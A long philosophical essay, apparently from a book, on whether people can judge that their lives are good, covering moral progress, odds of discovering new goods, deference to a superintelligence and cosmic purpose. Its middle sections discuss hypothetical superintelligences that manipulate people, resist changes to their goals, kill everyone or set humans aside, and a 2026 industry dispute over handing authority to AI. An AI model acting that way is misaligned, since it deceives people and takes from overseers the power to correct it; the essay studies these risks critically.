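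The group had given a name to a wrong. Without that name, Wood knew that something bad was happening to her, as James's dog knew it was in pain, but she couldn't easily explain it to an official or see it as part of a pattern. The new concept could also change how people judged their own lives. A woman who had blamed herself for leaving a job could now see that someone had driven her out. Yet the group appealed to goods that people had long recognised, such as control over one's own body and the chance to earn a living.

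Michele Moody-Adams argues that moral progress generally happens when people understand existing moral ideas, such as justice and compassion, more deeply and change their behaviour and institutions to match, rather than when they discover fundamentally new ideas. She also thinks that many defenders of slavery could have known better and chose not to find out. If so, their mistake is poor evidence that humans lack concepts of value.

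Her view fits both cases, but it would fit almost any other, because almost any new good could count as a deeper understanding of "well-being" if we use that word broadly enough. Symphonies did not exist in Aristotle's time. We could call the experience of hearing one a new good, or a new example of an old good, the awareness of beauty. We can't tell from the historical record how finely to divide goods up. And we recognise these cases as progress because they fit the values we have now. If people ever discovered a good unrelated to earlier ones, their neighbours might have dismissed it as an eccentricity.

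A further problem with using moral history as evidence is that we have to rely on our own moral judgement to say that the abolitionists improved on the Romans. In physics, by contrast, we can check that there has been improvement because predictions have become more accurate. Rosen points out that agreement can't establish moral improvement either, because the ancient agreement that slavery was justifiable was as widespread as the modern agreement that it is wrong. He has no doubt that the change was a huge improvement. But someone who doubted all present judgements about value could say only that either the Romans or we must be mistaken. She could not call the change an improvement, so she could not use it to show that such improvements are likely to continue.

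### Wrongs that nobody has noticed

Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, uses moral history to argue that our society is probably committing some grave, large-scale wrong without knowing it, as most other societies have. The Romans prided themselves on being civilised because they had abolished human sacrifice, but they still owned slaves and crucified people. Williams thinks we are in much the same position, because we can see how far our values have progressed but not how far they still have to go.

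He also argues from the number of things we could be wrong about. Suppose we are 95% confident in each of 15 independent claims, for example that our prisons are not a moral catastrophe and that our neglect of the world's poor is not. The chance that we are right about all 15 is 0.95^15, or about 46%, so we are probably wrong about at least one.

Joan could try the same calculation on the things she thinks make her life good. If she is 95% sure of each of 15 things, she is probably wrong about at least one. Williams's conclusion requires only one catastrophic wrong, but Joan's life could still be good if a few of the things she values turned out to be worthless. The chance that she is wrong about more than three is only about 0.5%. This assumes that her mistakes would be independent. If her mind is poorly equipped to judge value, as she began to suspect when she saw the beetle, she could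 be wrong about everything.

Williams assumes value realism about morality, and most of his examples involve no missing concepts, since people already argue about abortion, animals and prisons. He does allow that there may be a wrong nobody has raised. His strange example is that each human brain might contain two consciousnesses, one of which gives the orders while the other is frustrated and bored. There would then be 300 million slaves in America whom nobody had noticed. Even in this example, people would have missed a fact about who exists, and the wrong would be slavery, which they already recognize.

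Metcalf (2022), in *Underestimating the Problem of Evil*, thinks we can also learn something about the direction of our mistakes from the history of moral change. He infers that God's moral reasons are probably more demanding than most philosophers suppose, which makes it harder to explain why God would permit evil. Metcalf thus uses the history of moral attitudes to argue against belief in God, which Alston had defended by appealing to the history of discovery. Alston's argument, like the comparison with the dog, leaves open whether an unknown value would count for or against Joan's life.

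Williams wants societies to treat the search for their moral mistakes as urgent, and to keep enough money and flexibility in reserve to change course quickly once they find one. He does not recommend that anyone stop making moral judgements.

### The chance of discovering a new good

We can put a rough number on step 5 with the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession. Under this rule, if something has happened on *s* of *n* occasions, the chance that it will happen on the next is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Suppose nobody has discovered a basic good in the last 25 centuries. Then *s* is 0 and *n* is 25, so the chance of a discovery in the next century is 1/27, or a little under 4%.

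To find the chance of at least one discovery in the next 100 centuries, we first work out the chance of none. The chance that the next century brings no discovery is 26/27. If it brings none, there will have been 26 empty centuries, and the chance that the following one is also empty will be 27/28. We multiply the fractions for all 100 centuries:

26/27 × 27/28 × 28/29 × … × 125/126 = 26/126

Each numerator after the first cancels the denominator before it, which leaves 26/126 as the chance of no discovery. The chance of at least one is therefore 100/126, or about 79%.

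The rule assumes that the chance of a discovery is the same in every century and that a discovery in one century does not affect the chance in another. It also assumes that, before we look at the record, every value of this chance between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The rule's result depends heavily on these assumptions and on how we count the record.

| Assumption | Discovery in the next century | At least one in the next 100 centuries |
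|---|---|---|
| No discovery in 25 centuries | 3.7% | 79% |
| One discovery in 25 centuries | 7.4% | 96% |
| No discovery, but only the last two centuries count | 25% | 97% |
| No discovery in 25 centuries, and an even chance at the outset that there are no more goods to find | 0.1% | 3% |

The second row is for someone who thinks that people did discover one basic good in this period, perhaps personal autonomy. The third is for someone who agrees with Parfit that free moral inquiry is very recent. The last row shows how much Laplace's starting assumption matters. His rule treats every chance of a discovery, from 0 to 1, as equally likely. This gives no weight to a chance of exactly 0, so the rule in effect assumes that there is something left to find. If we instead start with even odds that the list is complete, 25 centuries without a discovery raise that probability to 26/27, and Tooley's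 view looks much better than Howard-Snyder's.

The assumption that the chance stays the same is also doubtful. Alston warned against reasoning like someone in 1850 who concludes that nobody will ever travel to the moon because nobody has yet. If we count 25 centuries without a moon voyage by 1850, the rule gives a 1 in 14 chance of one in the next two centuries. Astronauts landed in 1969, after people had acquired new means of travel. Descendants with better minds might likewise have new ways to discover goods.

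The 79% figure also has little to do with goods in particular. If nobody has shown in 25 centuries that friendship is worthless, the same rule gives a 79% chance that someone will in the next 100 centuries. Few people would accept that figure, because they think they know more about friendship than how long it has lasted.

### Would a new good overturn the old ones?

Even if we accept the 79%, it is only the probability that people will discover a good. Two different futures could follow from our history so far. In one, people discover a new kind of experience, as different from music as music is from food, and add it to the lives they already have. In the other, they discover a good that shows attachment to particular people to be a waste of time. Laplace's rule gives 79% in both cases because its only inputs are the number of centuries and the number of discoveries. Premise 3 of the argument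 for doubt, that unknown values could change the verdict on human lives, therefore needs separate support.

The history of physics suggests that even very surprising discoveries can leave most everyday judgements unchanged. Einstein replaced Newton's account of space and time, and according to his theory a moving car is shorter than a parked one. But at 100 kilometres an hour, a four-metre car shrinks by far less than the width of an atom. Physicists also learned that a table is mostly empty space, but carpenters' earlier measurements of tables were still correct. A new theory of value might similarly change our account of why friendship is good without changing our judgement that it is.

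Some everyday beliefs did not survive, though. People thought they could see the sun going round the Earth, until astronomers explained why it only looked that way. A more capable mind might likewise explain why Joan feels as she does about her friends even though her feelings are mistaken. The comparison with physics shows that she could keep her judgements after a great discovery, but it doesn't guarantee that.

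People have also stopped valuing some things. Many European gentlemen once thought a man could not live well unless he was ready to defend his honour in a duel, and hardly anyone thinks so now. But people still value friendship. Aristotle devoted two of the ten books of his *Nicomachean Ethics* to it, and readers today still recognise what he was praising.

People have revised the slave owner's verdict on his own life more than most such verdicts. He may have been right that his family and friends were good for him, but he was wrong to think he lived honourably, because he depended on people he was wronging. He only had to count his slaves among the people who mattered to see this, without discovering any new kind of good. On this evidence, Joan has more reason to ask whether anyone suffers to make the things she buys than whether her friendships are worthless.

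## The view that the answer should be left to a more capable mind

Joan might respond to the argument for doubt by putting the question off. If a more capable mind could judge her life better than she can, perhaps she should stop trying to judge it herself and wait for that mind's verdict, much as a man with an odd rash stops guessing and sees a dermatologist. But dermatologists already exist, whereas people may first have to build a mind that surpasses their own. At least one person has argued that they should build it for this purpose.

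### Yudkowsky's argument for building a better judge

As a self-taught teenager in the late 1990s, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that humans should build a superintelligence, a mind that far outperforms the best human minds in practically every field, and let it work out the meaning of life. He later became one of the best-known writers on the dangers of artificial intelligence. About ten years after making the argument, he reconstructed it in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, but by then he thought it was badly wrong.

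Yudkowsky began by admitting that he didn't know whether life has any meaning. If it has none, he reasoned, all outcomes are equally good and no choice can be a mistake, so we can ignore that possibility and act as if life has a meaning, whatever it is. Philosophers have looked for the answer for about 2,500 years. Yudkowsky thought the problem was too simple to have a complicated solution, so if humans could solve it, someone would have done so. He concluded that the solution lay outside "human concept-space", a claim of cognitive closure. He thought only a more capable mind could find it, so the right thing to do was to build one.

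Yudkowsky also had a reply to people who feared that the machine would kill everyone. He argued that if killing everyone is right, the machine should do it, and if nothing is right, building the machine isn't wrong. But people fear that the machine will kill everyone even though doing so is wrong. Yudkowsky ignored this possibility because he assumed that a sufficiently intelligent mind would find out what is right and do it.

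He warns that he may misremember the argument, but messages he sent to a mailing list at the time support his account. In *Re: Boredom* (1997), he wrote that creating a goal that justifies itself would require solving two other mysteries, the first cause of the universe and the nature of conscious experience. In *Re: Subjective Morality* (1999), he said that "what should I do now" is the same kind of question as asking what a particle's mass is, and that the answer is probably as unintuitive as quantum physics. If he knew the answer, he wrote, "I wouldn't be building SIs [superintelligences] to clue me in".

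### What cancels and what doesn't

We can test the argument with invented numbers. Suppose life is meaningless with probability 0.9. If life does have meaning, building the mind is worth +100 if it finds the good and pursues it, and −100 if it doesn't. Not building it is worth 0. Suppose the chance of success is 0.3.

| | Life is meaningless (probability 0.9) | Life has meaning (probability 0.1) |
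|---|---|---|
| Build the mind | 0 | (0.3 × 100) − (0.7 × 100) = −40 |
| Don't build it | 0 | 0 |

The expected value of building the mind is (0.9 × 0) + (0.1 × −40) = −4, so it is better not to build it.

Yudkowsky was right that the possibility that life is meaningless cancels out of the comparison. If its probability were 0.1 instead of 0.9, building would be worth −36 instead of −4, but it would still be worse than not building. With these values, building is worth the gamble only if the chance of success is above 0.5, and the argument gives no reason to think it is.

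The decision also depends on what happens if nobody builds a superintelligence. Yudkowsky feared that people would then soon destroy themselves with new weapons. Suppose there is a 50% chance of this, and that it would be as bad as building a superintelligence that fails. Not building is then worth 0.1 × −50 = −5, and building, at −4, is slightly better. But suppose people could safely wait and work on the problem until the chance of success rose to 0.6. Building later would then be worth 0.1 × (60 − 40) = +2. Humans therefore have to judge how dangerous the weapons are and how well they can design a superintelligence before there is one to ask.

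### Why Yudkowsky changed his mind

In *That Tiny Note of Discord*, Yudkowsky describes how his doubts began in 2000, when it occurred to him that some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life is meaningless. One of them was probably Brian Atkins, who was paying for his work. He could answer that if nothing is right, it isn't right to respect people's preferences either. But such people would still have a reason to oppose his project, and he didn't want to mislead someone who was helping him. So he began to think about what goals to give an AI in case it couldn't derive any from pure logic.

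His new thought suggests that the zeros in the "meaningless" column may be wrong. Suppose that, if life is meaningless, the machine has a 0.7 chance of doing something people desperately don't want, and that we count this outcome as −10. This lowers the value of building the machine by 0.9 × 0.7 × 10 = 6.3. Even with an 80% chance of success in the other column, which contributes +6, the total would be −0.3.

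If attitude-dependence is true, Joan's daughter would be as good for her in a meaningless world as in a meaningful one, because Joan would care about her just as much. This is a reply to the possible objection that we can't put people's preferences in a meaningless world on the same scale as real value in a meaningful one.

Yudkowsky also decided that he had confused an argument capable of moving any possible mind with what humans mean by "right". There may be no such argument, and if there is one, humans might not recognise its conclusion as right. In another message from January 1999, he had suggested defining objective morality as "the set of choices made by an SI". The machine could never be wrong by that definition, but only because the definition changes what people had meant by "morality".

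He had also not explained where the machine would get its method for finding out what is right. He had planned to start it with all its goals set to zero, but later realised that such a machine would have no reason to think about anything, including morality. Someone would have to program it to look for an answer and to recognise one. But a person who knew nothing about right and wrong would have no reason to choose one program over another.

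He concluded that he had never been as ignorant as he claimed. He had distrusted his moral instincts because they came from evolution, but his sense that evolution is a poor guide to morality was partly a moral instinct too. He had to start from some of his own judgements, such as that joy is better than sorrow, even if he later revised them. Joan has to do the same. If she asked a machine whether her life was good and it replied with a long number, she would think it had misunderstood her. She could think so only because she already has some idea of what a good life is.

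Confusion about the question might also explain why 2,500 years have passed without an answer. Yudkowsky came to think that he had been confused about it and had mistaken his confusion for a feature of the world. In the eighteenth century, many chemists believed that burning things gave off a substance called phlogiston. They could not work out its weight because it did not exist, not because the answer lay beyond human concepts.

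### Bostrom's case for deference

Nick Bostrom defends a more careful form of deference in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). He argues that a superintelligence could answer ethical questions more accurately than humans, to the extent that those questions have correct answers that one can reach by reasoning and weighing evidence. He adds that we could ask the superintelligence how we ourselves would judge something if we had better memories, more intelligence and a very long time to think. Someone who rejects value realism could still find that answer useful.

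In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom turned this into a principle of epistemic deference: a superintelligence's beliefs are more likely to be true than ours, so we should defer to its opinion whenever feasible. Suppose Joan gets 70% of yes-or-no questions of a certain kind right, an adviser gets 95% right, and their mistakes are independent. The adviser will be right and Joan wrong on 28.5% of the questions (0.95 × 0.3), and the reverse will happen on 3.5% (0.05 × 0.7). The adviser is therefore right in about 89% of their disagreements, so Joan should usually accept its answer.

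To use this calculation, she needs to know how reliable the adviser is on the kind of question she is asking. A good record in physics would not show that it is reliable about friendship, and it is hard to work out how an adviser could earn trust about the good life.

She would also need to know what the adviser wants. Bostrom stresses that the designers of a superintelligence would choose its original goals, and that well-meaning designers could make a terrible mistake, such as creating a world that people today would approve of but that had permanently lost something essential to human flourishing. If there are unknown goods, any list of values written today will leave them out.

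Bostrom therefore favours specifying a superintelligence's values indirectly. The designers would tell it how to work out what to aim for, instead of giving it a list of what is good. Similarly, a homeowner might ask a house-sitter to do whatever the homeowner would want done, because a list of instructions might not mention burst pipes.

The designers might tell the machine to do what is morally right. This is close to Yudkowsky's early plan, except that they would give the machine its goal instead of expecting it to find one. Bostrom points out in *Superintelligence* that the result could be disastrous for humans. If acting rightly means creating as much pleasure as possible, the machine might turn all the matter it could reach, including human bodies, into whatever produces pleasure most efficiently.

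### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a superintelligence should predict what humanity would wish for if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. It would act where these predicted wishes agreed, and would not guess where it couldn't predict them well enough.

Yudkowsky explains the idea with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside. The diamond is in box B, so a helper who hands over box A does what Fred asked without giving him what he wants. Fred also wants to kill Steve. He says this is to protect other people, but his real reason is that he hates Steve. He believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become a person who hates nobody. Without his hatred, he would be horrified by his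 plan, so Yudkowsky does not count the murder as part of what Fred would want.

Some predictions stay close to a person's present views, and others go far beyond them. Joan might agree at once that she would regret taking a certain job, accept another prediction only after years of education and argument, and find a third incomprehensible. Yudkowsky thought that incomprehensible predictions should count more as warnings than as instructions. He considered an 80% chance that our distant future selves will place enormous value on cheesecake for reasons we cannot understand. He thought this might not be a good reason to encourage people to fill their lives with cheesecake now, but would probably be a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have. Before finishing the paper, he decided that this rule was only a guess about what people would choose and need not be part of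 the initial design.

The rule is still a sensible response to the possibility of unknown goods. It gives Joan a reason not to destroy things that might turn out to matter, such as a forest or a dying language, but no reason to drop her friends for something she can't describe. Yudkowsky could imagine leaving the world to wishes that nobody today understands, but added, "I would want there to be a comprehensible reason."

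Yudkowsky also asked whether someone should look at the predicted outcome before the machine acts on it. An American from 1800 who saw the United States of 2000 might be glad that slavery had ended but disgusted by interracial marriage. Such a person might use a veto to block real moral progress. Without a veto, though, nobody could stop the machine if its designers had made a mistake. Yudkowsky considered appointing a "Last Judge", a person chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. He left open whether this would be necessary. The judge would have to rely on present human judgement, which the argument for doubt gives us reason not to trust.

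Yudkowsky saw an advantage in his proposal: humanity would never turn its destiny over to "an external god", because the machine would carry out humanity's own wishes. But the machine would therefore leave out anything good that humans would never value, however much they learned and grew. Yudkowsky replied that if there is a moral argument so clear that every open-minded human would accept it, the machine would predict that too. His reply should satisfy someone who accepts attitude-dependence, but a realist may think some goods would still be missing. Philosophers also disagree about whether an idealised version of Joan would be entitled to speak for the real one.

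### The long reflection

The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have suggested that humanity should work out the answer itself. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord proposes that people first make themselves safe from extinction and other permanent disasters. They would then spend perhaps centuries in a "long reflection" on what kind of future would be best, taking no irreversible steps until it was over.

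MacAskill supports the idea in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) by comparing it to choosing a restaurant. It is worth spending five minutes deciding where to have a two-hour dinner, which is about 4% of the length of the meal. If civilisation might last another million years, 4% of that would be about 40,000 years, so a few centuries of thought would be a much smaller share. He doubts that a full long reflection will happen but thinks we can try to get close to it.

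The young Yudkowsky thought the question was beyond human minds. Ord and MacAskill think that humans, or their descendants, could make progress on it given enough time and safety. Even if people need time, it is not obvious that they should wait to build a superintelligence, because waiting may be riskier than building. Bostrom argued in 2003 that people should build one as soon as possible, though with great care, partly because it could protect them from other dangers, such as nanotechnology weapons.

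The long reflection is a plan for a civilisation, and Joan can't follow it in her own life. Her daughter will grow up in a few years, and if Joan stops phoning her friends until the reflection ends, she will lose them. She can put off some decisions, such as whether to sell the family home, but she still has to live in some way in the meantime. Waiting for the answer would be one way to live, and she would have to decide now whether it was a good one.

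Even a civilisation could not suspend all its judgements. People would need to decide that safety and free debate were worth protecting, and to tell good arguments from bad ones. They might also need a powerful authority to prevent irreversible steps for centuries, and that authority could easily suppress the disagreement that makes reflection useful. So the proposal supports caution about permanent decisions, but it relies on present human judgement about how people should live in the meantime.

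### A mind might know what is good and not care

A mind that understood the good perfectly might still have no interest in it. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) defends the orthogonality thesis, that how intelligent a mind is places almost no limit, in principle, on what its ultimate aims could be. By "intelligence" he means skill at prediction, planning and finding the means to an end. A superintelligence might care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

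David Hume's view that beliefs can't motivate action without a desire supports Bostrom's thesis. If Hume was right, a mind could believe that kindness is good and still not want to be kind. But the thesis doesn't depend on Hume's view. Even if some beliefs can motivate by themselves, a very intelligent mind might never acquire them, or its other desires might override them.

Bostrom borrows an example from Parfit. A man cares about his future pains in the usual way, except that he is indifferent to any pain he will feel on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on Wednesday, though when Tuesday comes, he minds the agony as much as anyone would. Parfit thought this preference irrational, but the man could still be brilliant at planning, and might arrange to have all his dental work done on Tuesdays. Similarly, Bostrom says, there might be moral facts that would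 move anyone who fully understood them, and a superintelligence might lack whatever ability that understanding requires.

A mind that cared only about counting sand could know exactly what makes Joan's life good and use this knowledge to persuade her to help with the counting. It would tell her the truth about her life only if that served its goal. It would also have a reason to resist anyone who tried to change that goal, because it would count less sand if it came to care about something else. Bostrom used the same reasoning in 2003 to argue that a friendly superintelligence would stay friendly. But it also means that designers who made a mistake might find it very hard to correct.

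The thesis is about which minds are possible, not which ones people are likely to build, so it doesn't make a wise and caring machine impossible or even improbable. But it undermines Yudkowsky's early assumption that intelligence would be enough.

### Could knowledge of the good change what a mind wants?

Some realists would reply that knowledge of value can change what a rational mind wants. Oxford University Press' *What might superintelligences value?* (2015) contrasts Hume with Kantians, philosophers influenced by Immanuel Kant who, on the article's account, think that some things are worth wanting and that the desires of rational beings will converge as they learn more. One reader, Joe, commented that this was unfair to both Hume and Kant, and pointed out that Hume allowed new facts to change what a person wants. If you want a glass of gin and learn that it contains gasoline, you will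 no longer want to drink it. Hume's view is better understood as a claim about a person's most basic desires. In this example, you still want a pleasant drink and have only learned that this isn't one.

Bostrom can allow for sand-counting machines that don't understand value at all. The article argues that such a machine could not reliably look after us, because that would require understanding from the inside what it is like to have goals that others can thwart and relationships that can go well or badly. A machine that could look after us would therefore have to be a rational agent, and if Kantians are right, its values would converge with those of other rational agents. In trying to understand the universe, it might also discover a God or a cosmic purpose that changed what it wanted.

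But this wouldn't necessarily be good for humans. The article warns that a superintelligence might find a God to whom we are irrelevant, or realise that we don't matter, and reluctantly set us aside. So a machine designed to be friendly might stop being friendly because it had learned the truth. Bostrom's argument that a friendly mind would keep its goals assumes this can't happen.

The realist reply therefore makes it more plausible that a more capable mind would act on what it knew about value, but it doesn't make it safe for Joan to entrust her life to that mind. A determined realist could say that if the cosmic purpose is good, humans should want the machine to pursue it, whatever happens to them. But the realist would need a separate argument to show that such a purpose has any authority over how Joan should live.

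### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued publicly about a practical version of this question. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some employees of the AI company Anthropic thought humanity would hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. Her sources were people familiar with the company's internal discussions. She also cited past remarks by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, that society would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI, but that there would be many cases in which humans should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

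Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Neither named Anthropic. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains its model, Claude, not to undermine human oversight.

Amodei rejected the report the same day. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and said that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. He distinguished letting AI govern society from letting it complete a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios told Newsweek that it stood by its reporting. Mills's follow-up, *Anthropic CEO pushes back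 on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (2026), adds that Amodei accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products.

Some people may expect a handover to AI without wanting one. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports on a Harvard lecture by Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures. He said many people in the industry silently agree that AI will replace humans as the main force in society. He thought they agreed because it seemed inevitable to them, not because they thought it was good. Even if they are right that AI will take over, that is no evidence that it would judge human lives better than people do.

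The dispute was mostly about who should make decisions, whereas Bostrom's principle of epistemic deference is about whose beliefs are more likely to be true. A person can accept one kind of deference and refuse the other. Amodei said that society should never sacrifice "legitimacy or self-determination" for efficiency or security, and someone could agree with him while admitting that an AI would often decide better. Joan could believe everything a more capable mind told her about her life and still insist on choosing how to live it. Conversely, she could let a machine drive her daughter to school without asking it whether the school run was worth her time.

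## The view that a higher purpose could not settle whether our lives have meaning

As a teenager, Yudkowsky wanted a superintelligence to discover the meaning of life, and Frankl believed in a super-meaning that humans can't grasp. Suppose humanity has a higher purpose and a more capable mind tells Joan what it is. The philosophers Kurt Baier, Thomas Nagel and Robert Nozick all gave reasons to think that this would not settle whether her life has meaning, because she would still have to ask whether the purpose was worth serving. Premise 3 of the argument for doubt is that unknown values could change the verdict on human lives. The philosophers' arguments count against this premise, at least where the unknown value is a purpose for humanity.

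### Nagel on stepping back

In "The Absurd" (1971), Nagel begins by rejecting some common reasons for thinking that life is absurd. People say that nothing we do now will matter in a million years. Nagel replies that, by the same reasoning, nothing that will be true in a million years matters now, including the fact that our lives won't matter then. People also say that life is too short to have a point, but if a seventy-year life is absurd, living forever would only prolong the absurdity. Others complain that we do everything for the sake of something else, in a chain that leads nowhere. Nagel thinks such chains often end satisfactorily, since nobody needs a further reason to take an aspirin for a headache or to keep a child's hand off a hot stove.

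His own argument runs roughly as follows.

1. People can't help taking their lives seriously. They make plans, worry, and choose some things over others.
2. They can also step back and watch themselves doing this, as they might watch an ant climb a heap of sand.
3. They then see that their reasons rest on things they happen to care about, and that they can't defend caring about these things without relying on the same concerns again.
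4. To escape this doubt, they may look for a role in something larger, such as the progress of science or the glory of God.
5. But they can step back from the larger thing too, and ask what its point is.
6. So a larger purpose is open to the same doubt as a smaller one.

Joan stepped back in this way when she compared herself with the beetle. Suppose a more capable mind tells her that her school runs matter because one of her descendants will help to spread life through the galaxy. She can imagine watching life fill the galaxy, as she watched the beetle push its ball, and still wonder why that matters. If she answers that it is good for there to be more people living happy lives, she is relying on the kind of judgement she already made about her daughter.

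Nagel adds that a larger enterprise can give us the significance we seek only if we can understand why it is significant. A purpose beyond human understanding might exist, but it would not answer Joan's question, because she couldn't see why it mattered.

Nagel thought that human life is absurd with or without a higher purpose, because we can neither stop taking our lives seriously nor get rid of the doubt about whether they matter. He compared this to scepticism about the external world. A person can't prove that she isn't dreaming without relying on her senses, but she goes on believing in tables and chairs. He recommended irony instead of despair, because if nothing matters, the fact that nothing matters doesn't matter either. So he does not show that Joan's friendships are worthwhile, but at most that a cosmic purpose would be no easier to defend than they are.

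### Baier on people and tools

Baier distinguished two senses of "purpose" in a 1957 lecture in Canberra. A person has a purpose when she is trying to achieve something, as Joan is when she drives her daughter to school. A thing has a purpose when someone made it or uses it for something, as a farmer might plant a row of trees to break the wind. Trees that just grew there have no purpose in this sense, but there is nothing wrong with them. Baier thought that people who despair because nobody made humans for a purpose have confused the two senses. Joan would still have a purpose in driving her daughter to school even if nobody made humans for one.

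He also thought that God would degrade people by giving them a purpose the way we give one to a tool. Metz (2000), in *Could God's purpose be the source of life's meaning?*, quotes his example of a guest at a garden party who asks a man in servant's uniform, "What are you for?" The question is insulting because it implies that the man's own wishes count for little or nothing, and a morally perfect God would not treat people like that.

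Metz thinks God could avoid the insult by asking people to live morally and leaving them free to refuse. *How God could assign us a purpose without disrespect* (Metz 2013) compares this to paying for a haircut. The customer uses the barber as a means, but does not treat him merely as a means, as someone who held a gun to his head would. The philosopher Sagid Salles objects that God would still be either unfair or restrictive. If God gave everyone the same purpose, some people would be better placed than others to achieve it. If God gave people different purposes, someone whose purpose was to be a human rights lawyer could not find as much meaning in being a pianist. Metz answers that everyone could have the same purpose if meaning depended on how much progress each person made given her abilities.

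Metz is probably right that giving someone a purpose need not insult them. But if God only makes a request, Joan has to decide whether to accept it, and Metz asks separately whether fulfilling God's purpose would make her life meaningful. Baier's moral objection also applies only to a perfect being, because an alien that had bred humans for its own ends might not care whether it was degrading them.

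### Food for passing travellers

In *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), Nozick asks whether we would be satisfied with a trivial role in God's plan, such as fixing a mildly annoying leaky tap. He also imagines that humans exist to provide food for important travellers passing between galaxies. Humans would then have a God-given purpose that benefits beings who matter, but few people who hope that life has a purpose would be pleased to learn that it was this one.

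Nagel has a similar example, in which other creatures raise humans for meat. He gives two reasons why this would not make our lives meaningful. First, we still wouldn't know what was significant about the creatures' lives. Second, even if being food made our lives meaningful to the creatures, it is unclear how it would make our lives meaningful to us.

The philosopher Philip Goff thinks a cosmic purpose would add greatly to the meaning of our lives. In his book *Why?* (2023), he argues that helping to fulfil "the good purposes of the whole of reality" would be about as big a difference as anyone could make. Charles Repp replies in *Would our lives be more meaningful if the universe had a purpose* (2024), on the Blog of the APA, that a vote for a reform candidate counts the same however many other people support her. Joan's contribution would not grow just because the universe shared her aim.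 Goff's claim also covers only good purposes, which rules out most roles like feeding the travellers. But then the purpose adds meaning because it is good, and we need some way to tell that it is. In *Why?*, a John Templeton Foundation interview about the book, Goff accepts that many people live meaningful lives without considering cosmic purpose.

Baier, Nagel and Nozick argue differently, but they all imply that a purpose has to pass some test of worth that we apply. This could mean that a purpose is worthwhile only if it passes our test. A value realist would reject that, because she thinks our approval doesn't affect what is worthwhile. Or it could mean that Joan shouldn't accept that a purpose gives her life meaning until she has some reason to think it worthwhile. A realist can agree with this second claim, and the example of the travellers supports only this one.

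The difference matters because a realist can say that Joan's life might be meaningful because of a hidden purpose, or meaningless without one, and she would not know. Metz points out that such a theory could be true even if nobody knew what the purpose was. Utilitarians similarly think the right action is the one with the best results, although it is often very hard to know which action that is. The example of the travellers shows that a purpose does not give life meaning just because someone assigned it. Someone who thinks our lives are meaningless without a higher purpose therefore has to explain what that purpose would have that friendship lacks.

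### Could some purpose leave no room for doubt?

Nagel's fifth step is about every larger purpose, including those no human has thought of, and it is hard to see how he could know that it holds for all of them. A more capable mind might understand a purpose whose worth was as obvious as the badness of pain. Joan could still ask whether that purpose was really worth serving, just as she can ask whether agony is really bad, but asking would give her no reason to doubt it.

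This is a good reply to Nagel, but it also helps Joan. If being able to question something is not a reason to doubt it, she had no reason to doubt her friendships just because she could step back from them. She would need a higher purpose only if her friendships failed some test that it would pass.

Nozick tried to describe such a test. He thought a life gets its meaning by connecting with something beyond itself, such as children, friends or the pursuit of truth. But we can always "imagine drawing a boundary around all that", in a phrase the Blog of the APA quotes, and ask what the whole means. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person's life is meaningful because of her marriage, her husband is important because of his work, the work must matter because of something else, and so on. Nozick argued that the questions can stop only at something unlimited, which includes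 everything there is. Nagel's step back would then be impossible, because nothing would be outside it.

It would still be unclear why the unlimited has any meaning to pass on. Nozick suggested that it might be its own meaning, and *Transcending Limits* describes how he supported this with a comparison to infinite sets. You can pair every whole number with an even number (1 with 2, 2 with 4, and so on), even though the even numbers are only a part of the whole numbers. No finite set can be matched one for one with a part of itself in this way. The unlimited might similarly stand in a relation to itself that nothing limited can. This makes Nozick's idea less strange, but it doesn't show that the relation is one of meaning.

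Another problem is that Nozick doesn't explain which connections with the unlimited would give Joan's life meaning. If the unlimited includes everything, she is already part of it, but so is the beetle's ball. Pomona College's *Senior Literature Review Fall 2017* (2017) compares his idea with that of the philosopher Spinoza, who identified God with everything, and notes that it makes little sense to expect such a God to care about you.

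The questions may not need to go that far. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says, a limited thing might be meaningful in itself. Or, as Nozick later thought, it might get its meaning from something valuable but not itself meaningful, such as beauty. Even in 1981, he held that limited connections give our lives a limited meaning, though "we may thirst for more".

Many religious philosophers now take a similar position. They think God would greatly increase the meaning of our lives, but that people such as Albert Einstein and Nelson Mandela would have had meaningful lives even if there were no God. These examples won't persuade someone who accepts the argument for doubt, because they rely on the kind of judgment she distrusts. But if these philosophers are right, Joan's life might have less meaning than it could without being meaningless. A higher purpose might also carry a risk,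 because if she could gain a great deal of meaning by pleasing God, she could presumably lose as much by displeasing God.

The Jewish philosopher Emil Fackenheim thought that life gets its meaning from the meeting between God and human beings. *Life, Meaning and Value of* quotes him asking, "what could be more ultimate than the Presence of God?" Someone who had met God might not want to ask anything further. But a drug could also stop a person from wondering about the point of her life, so losing the doubt would not show that she had found the answer.

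### If the purpose comes from the source of value

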